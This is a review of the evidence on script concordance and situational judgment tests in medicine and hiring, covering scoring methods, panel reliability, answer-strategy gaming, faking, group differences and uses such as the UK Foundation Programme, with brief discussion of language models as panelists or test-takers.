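Cronbach's alpha, the usual evidence that an SCT is reliable, comes from one sitting with one panel. Lineberry and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure how much the scores would change with a different panel, or if the same people answered again. If a panel member carelessly picks −1 but would pick +1 a month later, aggregate scoring still gives partial credit to every candidate who picks −1.

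In *Experts' responses in script concordance tests*, Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019) had a panel of ten Argentine gastroenterologists answer 15 cases again after nine months. Their new answers matched the old ones only modestly, with a weighted kappa of 0.33. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the weighting gives partial credit for near misses.) After reading their colleagues' reasons, the experts changed their preferred answer in 30 of 150 instances.

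The question format caused some of the trouble. In 20% of instances, the expert wouldn't ordinarily have considered the proposed action, and in 36% the expert would have collected more information first. Even when experts agreed on how a finding changed the case for an action, they usually disagreed about how suitable the action was before the finding (118 of 133 instances). An SCT answer records only the change, so doctors who would treat the patient differently can give the same answer.

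But some of the disagreement was legitimate. The gastroenterologists often considered what was available where they worked, and a sensible plan in one hospital may be impossible in another. A panel's spread of answers therefore mixes error with real differences in practice, and the aggregate formula cannot separate them.

Wan and two colleagues welcomed such detailed checking in a commentary, *Expert responses in script concordance tests* (2019). In *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (2020), they replied that the gastroenterologists had faced complex and controversial cases, and that panels should be more consistent on the simpler cases used for students. That is probably true, but the main argument for using the SCT is that it covers difficult cases.

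Examiners could also ask panel members to justify their answers and remove the bad answers. *Script concordance test issues, the trail of expert calibration* (Perdrix, Pinsault and Dionne, 2026) tried this with 16 experienced physiotherapists and 21 questions. Of the 336 answers, 37 (11%) did not clearly match the expert's own written justification. For 20 of those, the justification was only incomplete, so the firmer figure is 17 (5%). A statistical search for answers that didn't fit the overall pattern flagged 11 answers, but none of the six clearest mismatches.

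The statistics did help identify errors by one expert, a physiotherapist who gave four of the 11 flagged answers. The physiotherapist's justifications fit the answers well enough, but two researchers independently reviewed those four answers and one other, and judged all five to be wrong. Perdrix and colleagues recommend combining both methods. Their panel was small and unusually uniform, so a typical panel may well contain more errors.

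### Avoiding the ends of the scale

Answers of −2 and +2 tend to earn less than answers near the middle. Test makers drop questions on which the whole panel agrees, and a panel is likely to agree when a finding nearly proves or rules out a diagnosis. The middle answers also have neighbors on both sides, so they earn partial credit more often.

In Lambert and colleagues' radiation oncology test, the panel's most common answer was 0 on 24% of the questions, −1 or +1 on 60%, and +2 on 10%. Suppose the most common answer earns a full point, each answer next to it earns a third of a point, and the others earn nothing. A candidate who always answers 0 would then score roughly 44%, and one who always answers +2 would score roughly 17%.

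Lineberry and colleagues tested how avoiding the ends of the scale affects scores by changing every −2 to −1 and every +2 to +1 in real examinees' answers. According to Wan, the average score rose from 49.5% to 69.2%. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have scored 57.6%, about eight points above the original average. Some people also choose strong answers more readily than others, regardless of their medical knowledge, and this lowers their scores. A language model that favored the ends of the scale would also score lower.

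*The script concordance test for clinical reasoning* (See, Tan and Lim, 2014) found a similar weakness in two tests on lung disease and critical care. Sixteen fellows and 10 residents took the tests, and the panel had 16 members. Avoiding the extreme answers would have raised the ten lowest scorers by at least one standard deviation on both tests.

Supporters of the SCT objected that Lineberry and colleagues had used a single test with only eight panel members. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues therefore ran simulations on three published tests with larger panels in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (2018). They calculated the average score from 100 sets of random answers and the score a candidate would get by answering 0 throughout.

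| Test | Panel members | Average examinee | Random guessing | 0 on every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 42 | 59.3 | 35.8 | 52.2 |
| Neurology | 16 | 67.9 | 35.9 | 53.2 |
| General surgery | 21 | 68.1 | 42.6 | 51.7 |

Random guessing scores 2.4 to 3.6 standard deviations below the average examinee. Answering 0 to every item does much better. This strategy reached the overall average in the 2013 reanalysis. It did not do so on any of these tests, but in radiation oncology it narrowly beat the average medical student, who scored 51.6. Lubarsky and colleagues, who include some of the SCT's main developers, accept that this is a significant threat to the test's validity.

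Whether answering 0 to every question passes a test depends on the pass mark. If the mark is two standard deviations below the average examinee's score, this strategy passes the radiation oncology and neurology tests and narrowly fails the surgery test. If the mark is two standard deviations below the panel's average, it is about 64.5 for radiation oncology. The strategy falls well short of that, but the average student also fails.

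Real candidates showed no sign of using 0 as a strategy. They answered 0 on 21% to 31% of the questions, about as often as the panels did. But Custers suggests that a weak student could use the strategy on part of the test, answering the questions they are sure about and putting 0 for the rest. On the radiation oncology test, a student who earned 80% of the credit on two-fifths of the questions and the usual 52% from answering 0 on the others would score about 63, which is above average.

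Test makers can reduce the benefit of always answering 0 by changing the mix of questions. When Lubarsky and colleagues removed, one at a time, the radiation oncology questions whose most common panel answer was 0, the score for answering 0 throughout fell from 52.2 to 27.7. That score fell more than two standard deviations below the average once such questions made up less than 7% of the test. Alpha hardly changed. But recognizing that a finding is irrelevant is an important clinical skill, and the shortened test would barely measure it. Custers adds that students would soon notice that 0 was rarely the best answer and start avoiding it.

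See and colleagues had found that avoiding extreme answers no longer helped when the panel's most common answer was an extreme on half the questions. Wan's school adopted a similar balance in 2013. In the third-year exam a year earlier, avoiding extremes would have raised the bottom tenth of students from 50.2% to 55.6%. In the balanced exams, it would have lowered scores from 57.4% to 46.7%, and answering 0 throughout would have earned 23.9%. The school also relabeled the ends of the scale "much less likely" and "much more likely," so that every answer describes a change in likelihood.

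Wan also looked at how 660 students had answered these exams. He counted students as avoiding the extremes if they used the middle three answers at least 15% more than the panel did. Of the students in the lowest quarter of scores, 55% did this, compared with 30% in the highest quarter. The habit evidently didn't help on balanced exams. Wan's data can't show whether the weaker students were trying to beat the test or didn't feel sure enough to choose a strong answer.

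### Students' reasons for their answers

Asking candidates to explain their answers is a more direct way to find out what an SCT measures. Wan and colleagues had 209 medical students type their reasons before answering practice questions, and collected 2,695 answers to 38 questions. They then compared each explanation with the panel's reasoning.

The scores appear to match the quality of the reasoning almost perfectly. The reasoning was sound for 1,673 of the 1,679 answers that earned full credit (99.6%) and 696 of the 700 that earned partial credit (99.4%). It was faulty for 312 of the 315 answers that earned no credit (99.0%).

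These figures are much less impressive than they seem, because "sound" meant that the student's reasoning matched the panel's. If the whole panel misread a finding, a student who misread it the same way would count as reasoning well. Wan alone coded the explanations, so nobody knows whether another reader would have agreed. An earlier study of pediatric trainees by Power, Lemay and Cooke, which Wan and colleagues cite, had more mixed results. Some trainees reached good answers by bad reasoning, some reasoned well but chose low-scoring answers, and some misread the question.

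One of Wan and colleagues' questions shows how this can happen. A 45-year-old man has had pain in his upper abdomen for three days, and antacids relieve it. Most of the panel thought this made an endoscopy much less appropriate. Many students assumed that the pain had come back, thought an endoscopy was more appropriate, and got no credit. Wan and colleagues classified these answers as sound reasoning without credit and rewrote the question to say that the pain was new. Yet they list only three answers of this kind in the entire study, which seems inconsistent with their statement that a "significant number" of students made this assumption.

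If 99.4% of the partial-credit answers came from sound reasoning, it isn't clear why the students who gave them deserved fewer points than those who agreed with the majority. The study gives some support for separating credit from no credit, but none for awarding different amounts of partial credit.

Response times provide some indirect evidence. In a 2006 experiment that Lubarsky and colleagues describe, people answered faster when a finding was highly typical of a diagnosis or incompatible with it than when it was merely atypical. Script theory predicts this, but so does the simpler idea that people answer easy questions quickly.

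### Other ways to score the same answers

Several researchers have kept the questions and the panel but changed the scoring formula. Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, compared five scoring methods on a 52-question test about acute abdominal pain. They gave the test to 56 medical students in Freiburg, Germany, and used a panel of 16 surgeons.

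The table shows each method applied to the earlier example of transient ischemic attacks and hypertension, in which nine of 15 panel members chose +1, three chose 0, two chose +2 and one chose −1. The last column gives the alpha that Goos and colleagues found on their own test.

| Method | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
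| Distance from the most common answer | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Distance from the panel's mean | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Average of aggregate and distance from the most common answer | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Single best answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.68 |

The distance methods start at one point and subtract a quarter of a point for each step away from the target:

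credit = 1 − |answer − target| / 4

The target is either the panel's most common answer or its mean, which is 0.8 in this example.

Each formula rests on a different assumption about judgment. Aggregate scoring treats an answer's popularity among experts as its merit and ignores the order of the scale. Distance from the mean makes sense if there is one true value and each expert's answer is a noisy estimate of it, so averaging cancels the errors. But if the experts are genuinely split, with half at −2 and half at +2, the best answer would be 0, which no expert chose. Distance from the most common answer and single-best-answer scoring are both based on there being one best answer, but only the distance method gives credit for near misses. Single-best-answer scoring effectively turns the SCT into a single-answer benchmark. Averaging the aggregate and distance scores is a compromise that separates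 near misses from reversals.

Goos and colleagues found that students' scores under the different scoring methods were closely correlated (0.81 to 0.99), but the choice of method could still decide who passes. On the scale where the panel averages 80 with a standard deviation of 5, the average student scored 63.9 with aggregate scoring and 71.2 with the single best answer. If the pass mark were 70, the average student would fail with aggregate scoring but pass with the single best answer.

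Goos and colleagues think the distance methods might be slightly better statistically, although they suspect that properties of the scales play a part. These methods also reward caution. Suppose the panel's most common answer varies across questions and is spread evenly over the five points. If scores depend on distance from that answer, a candidate who always answers 0 scores 70%, one who guesses at random scores 60%, and one who always answers +2 scores 50%. Balancing the questions therefore doesn't remove the advantage of middle answers under distance scoring, although it largely does under aggregate scoring. A consistent habit of giving mild answers could even raise alpha.

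*Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist exams in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, reports that Lineberry and colleagues recommend a three-point scale. A shorter scale would stop candidates from gaining by choosing +1 over +2, but it would raise the scores they could get by guessing. In Lubarsky and colleagues' simulations, random guessing on a three-point scale scored between 43.7 and 53.8. Candidates don't give probabilities in any of these methods, so the methods can't measure calibration.

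### Who sits on the panel

Deschênes and colleagues studied the panel for a related test that applies the same scoring to questions about professional conduct. The 14 panelists were experts in offering health services to French speakers in mostly English-speaking parts of Canada. They averaged 81.9% when their own answers counted toward the key and 76.2% when they didn't. An examiner who sets the pass mark relative to the panel's average could therefore raise the mark by almost six points by forgetting to exclude each expert's own answers when scoring that expert.

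When their own answers were left out of the scoring key, the experts' scores ranged from 52% to 85%. The lowest scorer may have been a poor expert, or may have had good reasons to disagree with the others. Wan mentions an SCT on which 27% of the residents scored above the panel's average, which is a problem if the panel is supposed to define expertise.

A larger panel makes the scoring key more stable, but test designers must still decide which profession or hospital the members should come from. At Wan's school, the panel consists of specialists and general practitioners who teach the students. That is a sensible way to test whether students have learned what their teachers think, but students from another school might lose points for following equally good local practice. Choosing a panel is even harder when testing a language model, which may advise people in hundreds of health systems.

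Agreement among experts is good evidence when each expert is fairly likely to be right and their mistakes are independent. But doctors who read the same textbooks and trained in the same hospitals can share mistakes. Most practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey greatly overestimated what a positive stress test shows. A panel drawn from that group might easily answer "much more likely" to a finding that supports only "more likely," and adding members would only make the wrong answer more stable.

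In 2014, Ahmadi and colleagues compared emergency consultants' judgments with published likelihood ratios. Lubarsky and colleagues count the results among the evidence against the usual interpretation of script concordance test (SCT) scores. Researchers who use the format sometimes acknowledge the limitation. Meurant and colleagues, for example, write that their scores reflect agreement with expert opinion and not an external standard. Test makers could base the answer key on likelihood ratios where good ones exist, but a panel is least needed for those questions.

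### Language models as the panel

Recruiting 15 specialists is slow and expensive. Hudon, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners Using AI-Generated Script Concordance Tests*, replaced them with language models. Bernard Charlin, a coauthor, helped invent the SCT. ChatGPT-4o wrote 32 questions about heart and lung problems, and 25 second-year medical students in Montreal answered them for practice.

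The six-member panel consisted of three systems: ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each took the test twice, once with the students' lecture notes and clinical guidelines in its prompt and once without. ChatGPT-4o, which also wrote the questions, therefore supplied two of the six sets of answers.

The students averaged 22.8 out of 32, and alpha was 0.76. Their answers correlated at 0.64 with those of the models that had the course materials and at 0.41 with those of the models that didn't. Hudon and colleagues conclude that models given course materials can "reliably simulate expert clinical reasoning." Their study can't show this, because no human experts answered the questions. The higher correlation shows that students and models agree more when both have read the same course materials, and second-year students are not a standard of expertise.

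The individual questions also raise doubts. Every student got full credit on four of them, including one about whether a chest X-ray helps to distinguish pneumonia from bronchitis. Those questions contain little uncertainty for an SCT to measure. On another, students averaged only 0.15 points when judging how a normal oxygen level affects the hypothesis of pneumonia severe enough to need a hospital stay. Either nearly all the students or the models misjudged a fairly simple finding, and a panel of lung specialists could have settled which.

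The scoring also differs slightly from the usual aggregate method. Hudon and colleagues gave 0.75 points for many answers, which the standard formula can't produce with a panel of six. A score of 0.75 requires at least seven members, with four choosing the most common answer and three choosing another.

None of this matters much for practice questions, because the students received an explanation with every answer and could discuss a doubtful one with a teacher. Using a key made by models to test another language model would be a much bigger problem, because the score would measure how closely one model agrees with others. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, as Nananukul and Kejriwal's results on single-answer questions suggest, and the key would count those mistakes as correct. A model that interpreted a finding better than the panel would lose points, while a copy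 of a model on the panel would probably score very well.

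## The situational judgment test in hiring and professional selection

Webster, Paton and colleagues (2020) point out in *Situational judgement test validity for selection* that regulators usually discipline practicing doctors for personal conduct rather than a lack of skill or knowledge. A script concordance test is of little use for assessing conduct, but a situational judgment test can include questions about what to do when a colleague smells of alcohol or a team won't follow an order.

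Oil companies and US government agencies were using situational judgment tests decades ago, mostly to pick supervisors. Interest revived in 1990, when Stephan Motowidlo, Marvin Dunnette and Gary Carter tried out what they called a "low-fidelity simulation" on managers from seven companies. Candidates read about a situation and pick from a list of responses, which is far cheaper than having them perform the task in a high-fidelity simulation, such as a flight simulator. Employers who use low-fidelity simulations assume that people's answers on paper are related to how they behave at work.

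The National Research Council's *Situations and Situational Judgment Tests* (2015), written for the US Army, reprints an item about a squad leader on a field exercise. It is time to sleep, and nobody has put up the tent. It may rain, and the soldiers know they would be better off inside, but they are tired and want to go to bed. Test-takers must judge what the leader should do.

1. Promise light duty the next day to the first four soldiers who volunteer.
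2. Have everyone sleep without a tent.
3. Tell the squad that they will all put up the tent together.
4. Sympathize with their tiredness, but insist that the tent go up before anyone sleeps.

Most people would reject the second option. Choosing between the third and fourth is harder, and no fact about tents or rain would settle it.

### Building a test

Test developers usually start by collecting critical incidents. They ask people who know the job to describe particular occasions when someone handled a problem well or badly, including what led up to the problem and how it turned out. They then rewrite each incident as a short scene that stops just before the decision.

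Next, the developers need responses that real candidates might find attractive. They commonly show the scenes to people who do the job, including some beginners, and ask what they would do. The developers then merge similar answers and keep four or five that differ in quality. Bad options that developers write themselves are often too obviously bad.

Developers then need a scoring key, which they can make in three main ways. The most common is expert consensus, in which experienced people rate or rank the options and their average or most common answer becomes the key. Developers often drop items on which the experts disagree too much, whereas an SCT tries to preserve some of the panel's disagreement and give credit for it. The SJT therefore often has the more conventional key, despite its reputation as a test without right answers.

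A second method derives the key from a theory. de Leng, Stegers‐Jager and colleagues (2018), in *Integrity situational judgement test for medical school selection*, took their scenes from critical-incident interviews but wrote the options to fit two psychological models. The desirable options expressed honesty and humility, and the undesirable ones expressed cognitive distortions, the excuses people make for bad behavior. They gave the test to 402 prospective applicants at a Dutch medical school. A key like this at least makes clear what the test is supposed to measure. But a humble response may be a poor one in a particular situation, and it would still score well.

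The third method is to weight answers by how closely they are associated with good performance. Suppose 60% of highly rated squad leaders choose the fourth option and only 35% of poorly rated ones do. The fourth option then gets a positive weight, whatever the experts think of it. This is the only one of the three kinds of key that depends on something that happened outside the test. But it requires performance data from many people. With dozens of options, some differences will also appear by chance, so developers have to check the weights on a second group. The weights also reflect the opinions of the supervisors who did the rating.

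### Answer formats and a worked score

Candidates may choose the best option (or the best and the worst), rank all of them, or rate each one separately. Of the 30 medical studies that Webster and colleagues reviewed, 12 used ranking, eight had candidates choose the most appropriate behavior and six used ratings. Only one used open responses, where candidates write what they would do and someone has to mark it. In a simpler version, candidates rate a single description of something a worker did. In an example from the National Research Council, a designer who disagrees with the team raises his voice, lists his degrees and storms out. Ratings of such incidents predict performance even though the task seems too easy, perhaps because someone who can't see what is wrong with that behavior is likely to have problems at work. Martín-Raugh, Gallegos and colleagues point out in *The Validity of Single-Response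 Situational Judgment Tests* that this version also saves experts from having to write and evaluate a set of options.

Ratings are often scored by their distance from the key. Suppose experts rate the four tent options on a scale from 1 (very ineffective) to 7 (very effective), and their average ratings are 3, 2, 4 and 5. (These numbers are invented.) For each candidate, the examiner adds up the gaps between the candidate's ratings and the key:

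distance = |rating 1 − key 1| + |rating 2 − key 2| + |rating 3 − key 3| + |rating 4 − key 4|

The largest possible distance with this key is 4 + 5 + 3 + 4 = 16, so a score between 0 and 1 is

score = 1 − distance / 16

| | Light duty | No tent | Work together | Sympathize and insist | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 |
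| Carla | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0.50 |

Ben gave every option the same rating, yet he easily beats Carla, who put the options in exactly the same order as the experts but gave higher ratings than they did. SCTs have a similar problem, because a candidate can gain by staying in the middle of the scale.

One remedy is to subtract each person's average from their ratings, and the key's average from the key, before comparing them. The key and Carla's ratings both become −0.5, −1.5, +0.5 and +1.5, so her distance is 0. Ana stays at 2 and Ben at 4, so the order of the three candidates changes completely. In 2011 Michael McDaniel and colleagues reported that adjusting for people's average rating, and for how widely they spread their ratings, made SJT items better predictors. The adjustment also substantially reduced the gap between white and Black test takers in the United States, because part of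 that gap came from average differences in how often the two groups use the ends of a rating scale.

Ranking avoids the problem because everyone has to use the same set of ranks. But ranks don't show whether a candidate thought the top two options were nearly equal or far apart, which might be exactly what an examiner wants to know about judgment under uncertainty.

### "Should do" and "would do"

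The squad leader item asks what the leader *should* do. Other tests ask what the candidate *would* do, or would be most and least likely to do. This wording is the response instruction, and it affects what the test measures. The main evidence is a 2007 meta-analysis by McDaniel, Hartman and colleagues, *Situational Judgment Tests, Response Instructions, and Validity*. The National Research Council, drawing on this and related work, gives these correlations between SJT scores and other tests:

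| Instruction | Cognitive ability | Agreeableness, emotional stability, conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| What should one do? | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| What would you do? | 0.17 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

Asking what a candidate "should" do makes the test a little more like an intelligence test, and asking what they "would" do makes it more like a personality questionnaire. McDaniel and colleagues found that differences in the scenes used for the two kinds of test did not explain this pattern. The instruction made little difference to how well scores predicted job performance.

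Those results come largely from people with nothing to gain by a high score. An applicant for a job or a university place has a reason to answer "would" questions as if they were "should" questions. *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity* (2009) describes a test of this during a medical college admission exam. The researchers randomly assigned 2,184 candidates to the "would" or the "should" instruction and kept the items the same. Average scores hardly differed. If candidates given the "would" instruction had reported their real habits, they should have scored worse, because most people don't always do what they know is best. The most likely explanation is that nearly everyone gave the answer they thought was best.

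So in a high-stakes exam, both versions probably measure knowledge of what one should do. Webster and colleagues describe this knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for good behavior. A candidate might know how to confront a drunk colleague and still not do it. Similarly, a chatbot that picks the right option from a list might not act that way in practice.

### How well scores predict performance

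The evidence that SJTs predict later performance is much stronger than the evidence that SCTs do. In *Use of situational judgment tests to predict job performance* (2001), McDaniel, Morgeson and colleagues combined 102 correlations from 10,640 people and estimated the correlation with job performance at 0.34. The 2007 meta-analysis estimated it at 0.26. Both estimates correct for the unreliability of performance ratings, but not for the lack of performance data on rejected applicants.

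Webster and colleagues pooled 50 correlations from 26 studies, all in medical selection, and found an overall correlation of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.39). The outcomes, which included supervisors' ratings, interviews and clinical exams, all had some interpersonal component. With a correlation of 0.32, about 60% of the people in the top half on the test will be in the top half on the outcome, compared with 50% if test scores were unrelated to the outcome. That is useful to a medical school with thousands of applicants, but the test predicts rather little about any one of them.

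Individual correlations also varied widely around the average, from 0.04 to 0.72, and almost none of that variation was due to chance. Correlations were about 0.2 higher in studies of qualified doctors applying for further training than in studies of applicants to medical school. Webster and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that supervisors see more of a working doctor than a tutor sees of a student, and that test writers can draw on more realistic incidents when the candidates have already worked in hospitals.

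Some of the highest figures have also been corrected for unreliable measurement:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

If the observed correlation is 0.20, the test's reliability is 0.46 and the outcome's reliability is 0.60, the correlation corrected for unreliability in both is 0.38. Correcting for the outcome's unreliability is reasonable, because a doctor's true performance doesn't depend on how carefully a supervisor rates it. Correcting for the test's unreliability is more doubtful when a school is deciding whether to use the test, because the school has to select people with the test as it is.

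The National Research Council cites an average alpha of 0.46 across 56 published reliability coefficients for SJTs. Alpha is low partly because one SJT may mix leadership, honesty and tact, and someone good at one may be bad at another. Reliability can be higher when measured by giving the same people the same test twice. That is a reason to trust the scores more, but it doesn't establish which qualities they measure.

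The longest follow-ups come from Belgium, where the admission exam for medical and dental studies included a video SJT about dealing with patients. Lievens and Sackett (2012), in *The Validity of Interpersonal Skills Assessment Via Situational Judgment Tests*, followed 723 students from admission into employment. SJT scores predicted performance in internships seven years later and in jobs nine years later, and improved on predictions from cognitive tests alone. Webster and colleagues report a correlation of 0.22 for internships and list a second correlation from the study of 0.21. The second estimate is quite uncertain, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.38 that implies a sample of little more than a hundred people.

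These correlations are small, but they span nine years and leave out the weakest applicants, who never became doctors. In the mediation analysis, students who knew more about interpersonal behavior at admission behaved better in their internships, which in turn predicted their behavior on the job. This is about the best evidence available that SJT answers have some connection to later conduct.

Other Belgian results are consistent with this. *Evaluating the validity of an integrity-based situational judgement test* summarizes a study of 7,197 students in which SJT scores correlated between 0.10 and 0.38 with grades in interpersonal courses, with higher correlations in later years. *Adjusting medical school admission* describes another study, of 5,444 candidates. SJT scores correlated 0.15 with supervisors' ratings of those who became general practitioners and 0.12 with results on a clinical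 exam with staged cases. In the same study, cognitive tests better predicted the outcomes that had less to do with interpersonal skill.

Studies outside Belgium have covered shorter periods. *The Predictive Validity of a Text-Based SJT* followed 218 students at four British medical and dental schools who had taken the first SJT in the UK Clinical Aptitude Test in 2013. Two years later, their scores correlated at 0.24 with tutors' ratings of their integrity, teamwork and ability to see other people's points of view.

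Tests of interpersonal skill often don't mainly predict interpersonal performance. In *Situational Judgment Tests*, a 2010 meta-analysis, Christian, Edwards and Bradley complain that many researchers never say what their SJTs measure. The National Research Council reports from the same meta-analysis that interpersonal SJTs correlated at 0.25 with the technical side of job performance and at 0.21 with the interpersonal side. Perhaps supervisors who like someone rate everything about them highly, or perhaps the tests measure something more general, such as common sense or reading ability.

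### Answering without the situation

In *How "Situational" Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?* (2015), Stefan Krumm and colleagues deleted the descriptions of the situations and gave people only the response options. Across three studies, this made no significant difference to scores on 43% to 71% of the items. The result held for different topics, groups of people and response instructions.

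The tent item shows how this could happen. A candidate who sees only the four options can work out that someone doesn't want to put up a tent. Bribing volunteers sounds weak, and giving up sounds worse. Acknowledging people's feelings while holding firm sounds like standard management advice. When Krumm and colleagues asked people to think aloud, those who scored well without the descriptions were relying on general rules of this kind.

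A finding of no significant difference doesn't prove there is no difference, since a study can miss a small effect on a single item. The description did matter on the other 29% to 57% of items, and it tended to matter more when the test covered job knowledge and when the options stated rules that apply only in certain contexts. Still, most people would expect a situational judgment test to require reading the situation, and half the questions can be answered without it.

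Lievens and Motowidlo accepted much of the point. In a 2016 article, they proposed treating SJTs as measures of general domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of what usually works with people. On this view, candidates have beliefs about how effective it is to be considerate, firm or honest, and they apply these beliefs to whatever situation the test presents. The beliefs may partly reflect personality, since agreeable people tend to overrate agreeable responses. This view explains how the tests can predict performance even when the situation hardly matters, but accepting it means giving up the claim that they measure how someone reads a particular situation.

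Others have tried to defend that claim by asking about the situation separately. Rockstuhl and four colleagues (2015) compare the usual SJT to a test of math word problems in which only the final answer counts. A student has to turn the story into equations and then solve them, and a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. The researchers asked candidates to describe what the people in each scene were thinking, feeling and intending. How well candidates did this helped predict their performance, even after accounting for the responses they chose.

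Freudenstein and colleagues (2020) instead had candidates rate each situation on a set of broad characteristics. These ratings also added to the prediction. But candidates' impressions of the situation were related to their answers even when the researchers removed the description, so candidates were apparently inferring a situation from the answer options. *The importance of situation evaluation and the ability to identify criteria* (Wang, Oostrom and Schollaert, 2023) describes the dispute as unresolved and cites a 2022 study that found that the descriptions played a small but important role.

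Wang and colleagues then ran three studies with a test of cooperativeness. In the second, with 136 students and 154 employees, how people read the situation predicted which responses they favored. It also predicted supervisors' ratings of how well they did their tasks and peers' ratings of how they treated others, beyond what their SJT answers predicted. The third study, with 266 people, gave similar results regardless of which questions came first. So people differ in how they read situations, and these differences matter at work, but a standard SJT captures only part of them.

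Krumm and colleagues' experiment is easy to repeat with a language model. Models are trained on a great deal of advice about how to behave at work. If a model scores nearly as well with the scenes deleted, its score is poor evidence that it can weigh the details of someone's problem.

### Faking and coaching

Applicants can fake a personality questionnaire by claiming to be tidy and calm. SJTs that ask what someone should do are harder to fake this way, because a candidate who gives the best answer has shown that they know it. Several studies have found that SJTs that ask what someone would do are easier to fake. The National Research Council sees a trade-off, since these tests also show smaller score differences between racial groups.

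Candidates can also try to guess what the examiner is looking for. Psychologists call skill at this the ability to identify criteria. In Wang and colleagues' studies, people with more of this ability gave higher-scoring answers, and their peers also rated their interpersonal performance higher, beyond what their SJT answers predicted. Working out what others expect is a social skill that many jobs reward. Guessing is a bigger problem when a test is meant to measure honesty, because a dishonest person may be very good at guessing what an honest one would say.

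Coaching raises a similar worry, and some applicants can afford more of it than others. Stemig, Sackett and Lievens (2015), in *Effects of Organizationally Endorsed Coaching on Performance and Validity*, studied an SJT for medical school admission when several kinds of preparation were available. Commercial coaching seemed less effective than people had thought, while materials from the organization running the test may have helped more. Scores predicted later performance as well as before. Stemig and colleagues therefore recommend giving effective coaching to everyone. This is sensible, though applicants choose their own preparation, and those who study the official materials may differ from the rest in other ways.

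The most worrying coaching teaches tricks unrelated to the content. Telling candidates to avoid the ends of the rating scale can raise their scores under distance scoring, as Ben's 0.75 suggests. McDaniel and colleagues found in 2011 that their adjustment for rating habits often removed this advantage.

### Culture and group differences

The tent item comes from the US military. An officer in a stricter army might think a leader who discusses the soldiers' feelings has already lost authority, and an expert panel from that army could reasonably produce a different key. *Situational judgment tests* (Lievens, Peeters and Schollaert, 2008) describes a test that predicted performance in Britain and Australia but not in Mexico. Developers can have local experts make a new key, but a new key won't help if the scene makes no sense locally or if the best local response isn't on the list.

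All 30 medical studies in Webster and colleagues' review come from high-income countries, 19 of them from the United Kingdom, so the correlation of 0.32 may not hold elsewhere.

Group differences within a country have mattered more in practice. In the United States, white test takers outscore Black test takers by an average of 0.38 standard deviations on SJTs and about 1.0 on cognitive tests, according to a 2008 meta-analysis by Deborah Whetzel and colleagues that the National Research Council cites. If scores follow a bell curve, about 35% of Black candidates would score above the white average on an SJT, compared with 16% on a cognitive test. The smaller gap is a large part of why SJTs appeal to employers, who can recruit a more diverse group by adding one to their selection process.

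The gap between groups varies with the test and is usually larger under "should do" instructions, which put more weight on cognitive ability. Some studies found smaller gaps on video tests, which can help by reducing the amount of reading, but two studies of hourly service workers still found gaps of 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations on such tests. Women outscored men by 0.26 standard deviations on the Belgian medical SJT.

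A gap between groups' scores doesn't prove that a test is biased, because the groups can differ in experience or schooling that matters for the job. Researchers can test for bias by checking whether people from different groups with the same score go on to perform equally well. This check isn't conclusive, because supervisors' ratings of that performance may reflect prejudice.

### Casper, PREview and the UK Foundation Programme

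Medical schools have widely adopted SJTs, partly because interviewing every applicant is expensive. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a meta-analysis with literature searches up to April 2025, reports that more than one million applicants took open-response SJTs for more than 500 programs over the past decade.

Casper is the best known of these tests. Applicants watch or read about a dilemma and answer questions about it in their own words, and human raters score the answers. Applicants can't pick the option that sounds right because there are no options, which removes the easiest shortcut in Krumm and colleagues' experiment. They can also say what their answer depends on. But the score depends on the raters, who may reward fluent writing. *What Open-Response SJTs Can Tell Us About Future Professional Performance*, from Casper's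 seller, Acuity Insights, argues that Casper meets a need because grades reveal little about communication and empathy. That may be true of grades, but it isn't evidence for Casper. In 2020, Webster and colleagues found only one eligible Casper study, in which Casper scores had a correlation of 0.13 with interview scores. The later meta-analysis found 27 eligible studies of open-response tests.

In the Association of American Medical Colleges' (AAMC) PREview exam, applicants read scenes from student life and rate how effective each of several responses would be on a four-point scale. They get full credit for matching the ratings of a group of medical educators and partial credit for coming close. The scale has no neutral middle, which leaves less room for Ben's strategy. PREview is much easier to score consistently than Casper, but applicants who disagree with the educators for a good reason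 can't explain why.

The United Kingdom used an SJT to help decide where new doctors would work. Graduates enter the two-year Foundation Programme and must complete the first year to gain full registration. Until the 2023 intake, the UK Foundation Programme Office (UKFPO) ranked applicants on their medical school performance and SJT score combined. The highest-ranked applicants got their preferred region first, so a few points on the SJT could determine whether someone spent those two years near their family.

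Sam and colleagues argued in *Time for preference-informed foundation allocation?* (2022) that neither score was fit for purpose and that ranking made medical students compete when the health service needed them to cooperate. They also showed that British students from ethnic minorities had consistently received lower SJT scores from 2013 to 2020.

The UKFPO dropped both scores starting with the 2024 intake. A computer now gives every applicant a rank unrelated to merit, and an algorithm tries to give as many people as possible their first choice. According to the *Foundation programme allocation system survey* by the BMA, the British doctors' union, about two-thirds of the medical students who responded to a consultation had supported a change of system. The UKFPO said it removed the SJT because the new method didn't need one. It kept the test for recruiting doctors directly into the second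 year, which suggests it hadn't concluded that the test didn't work.

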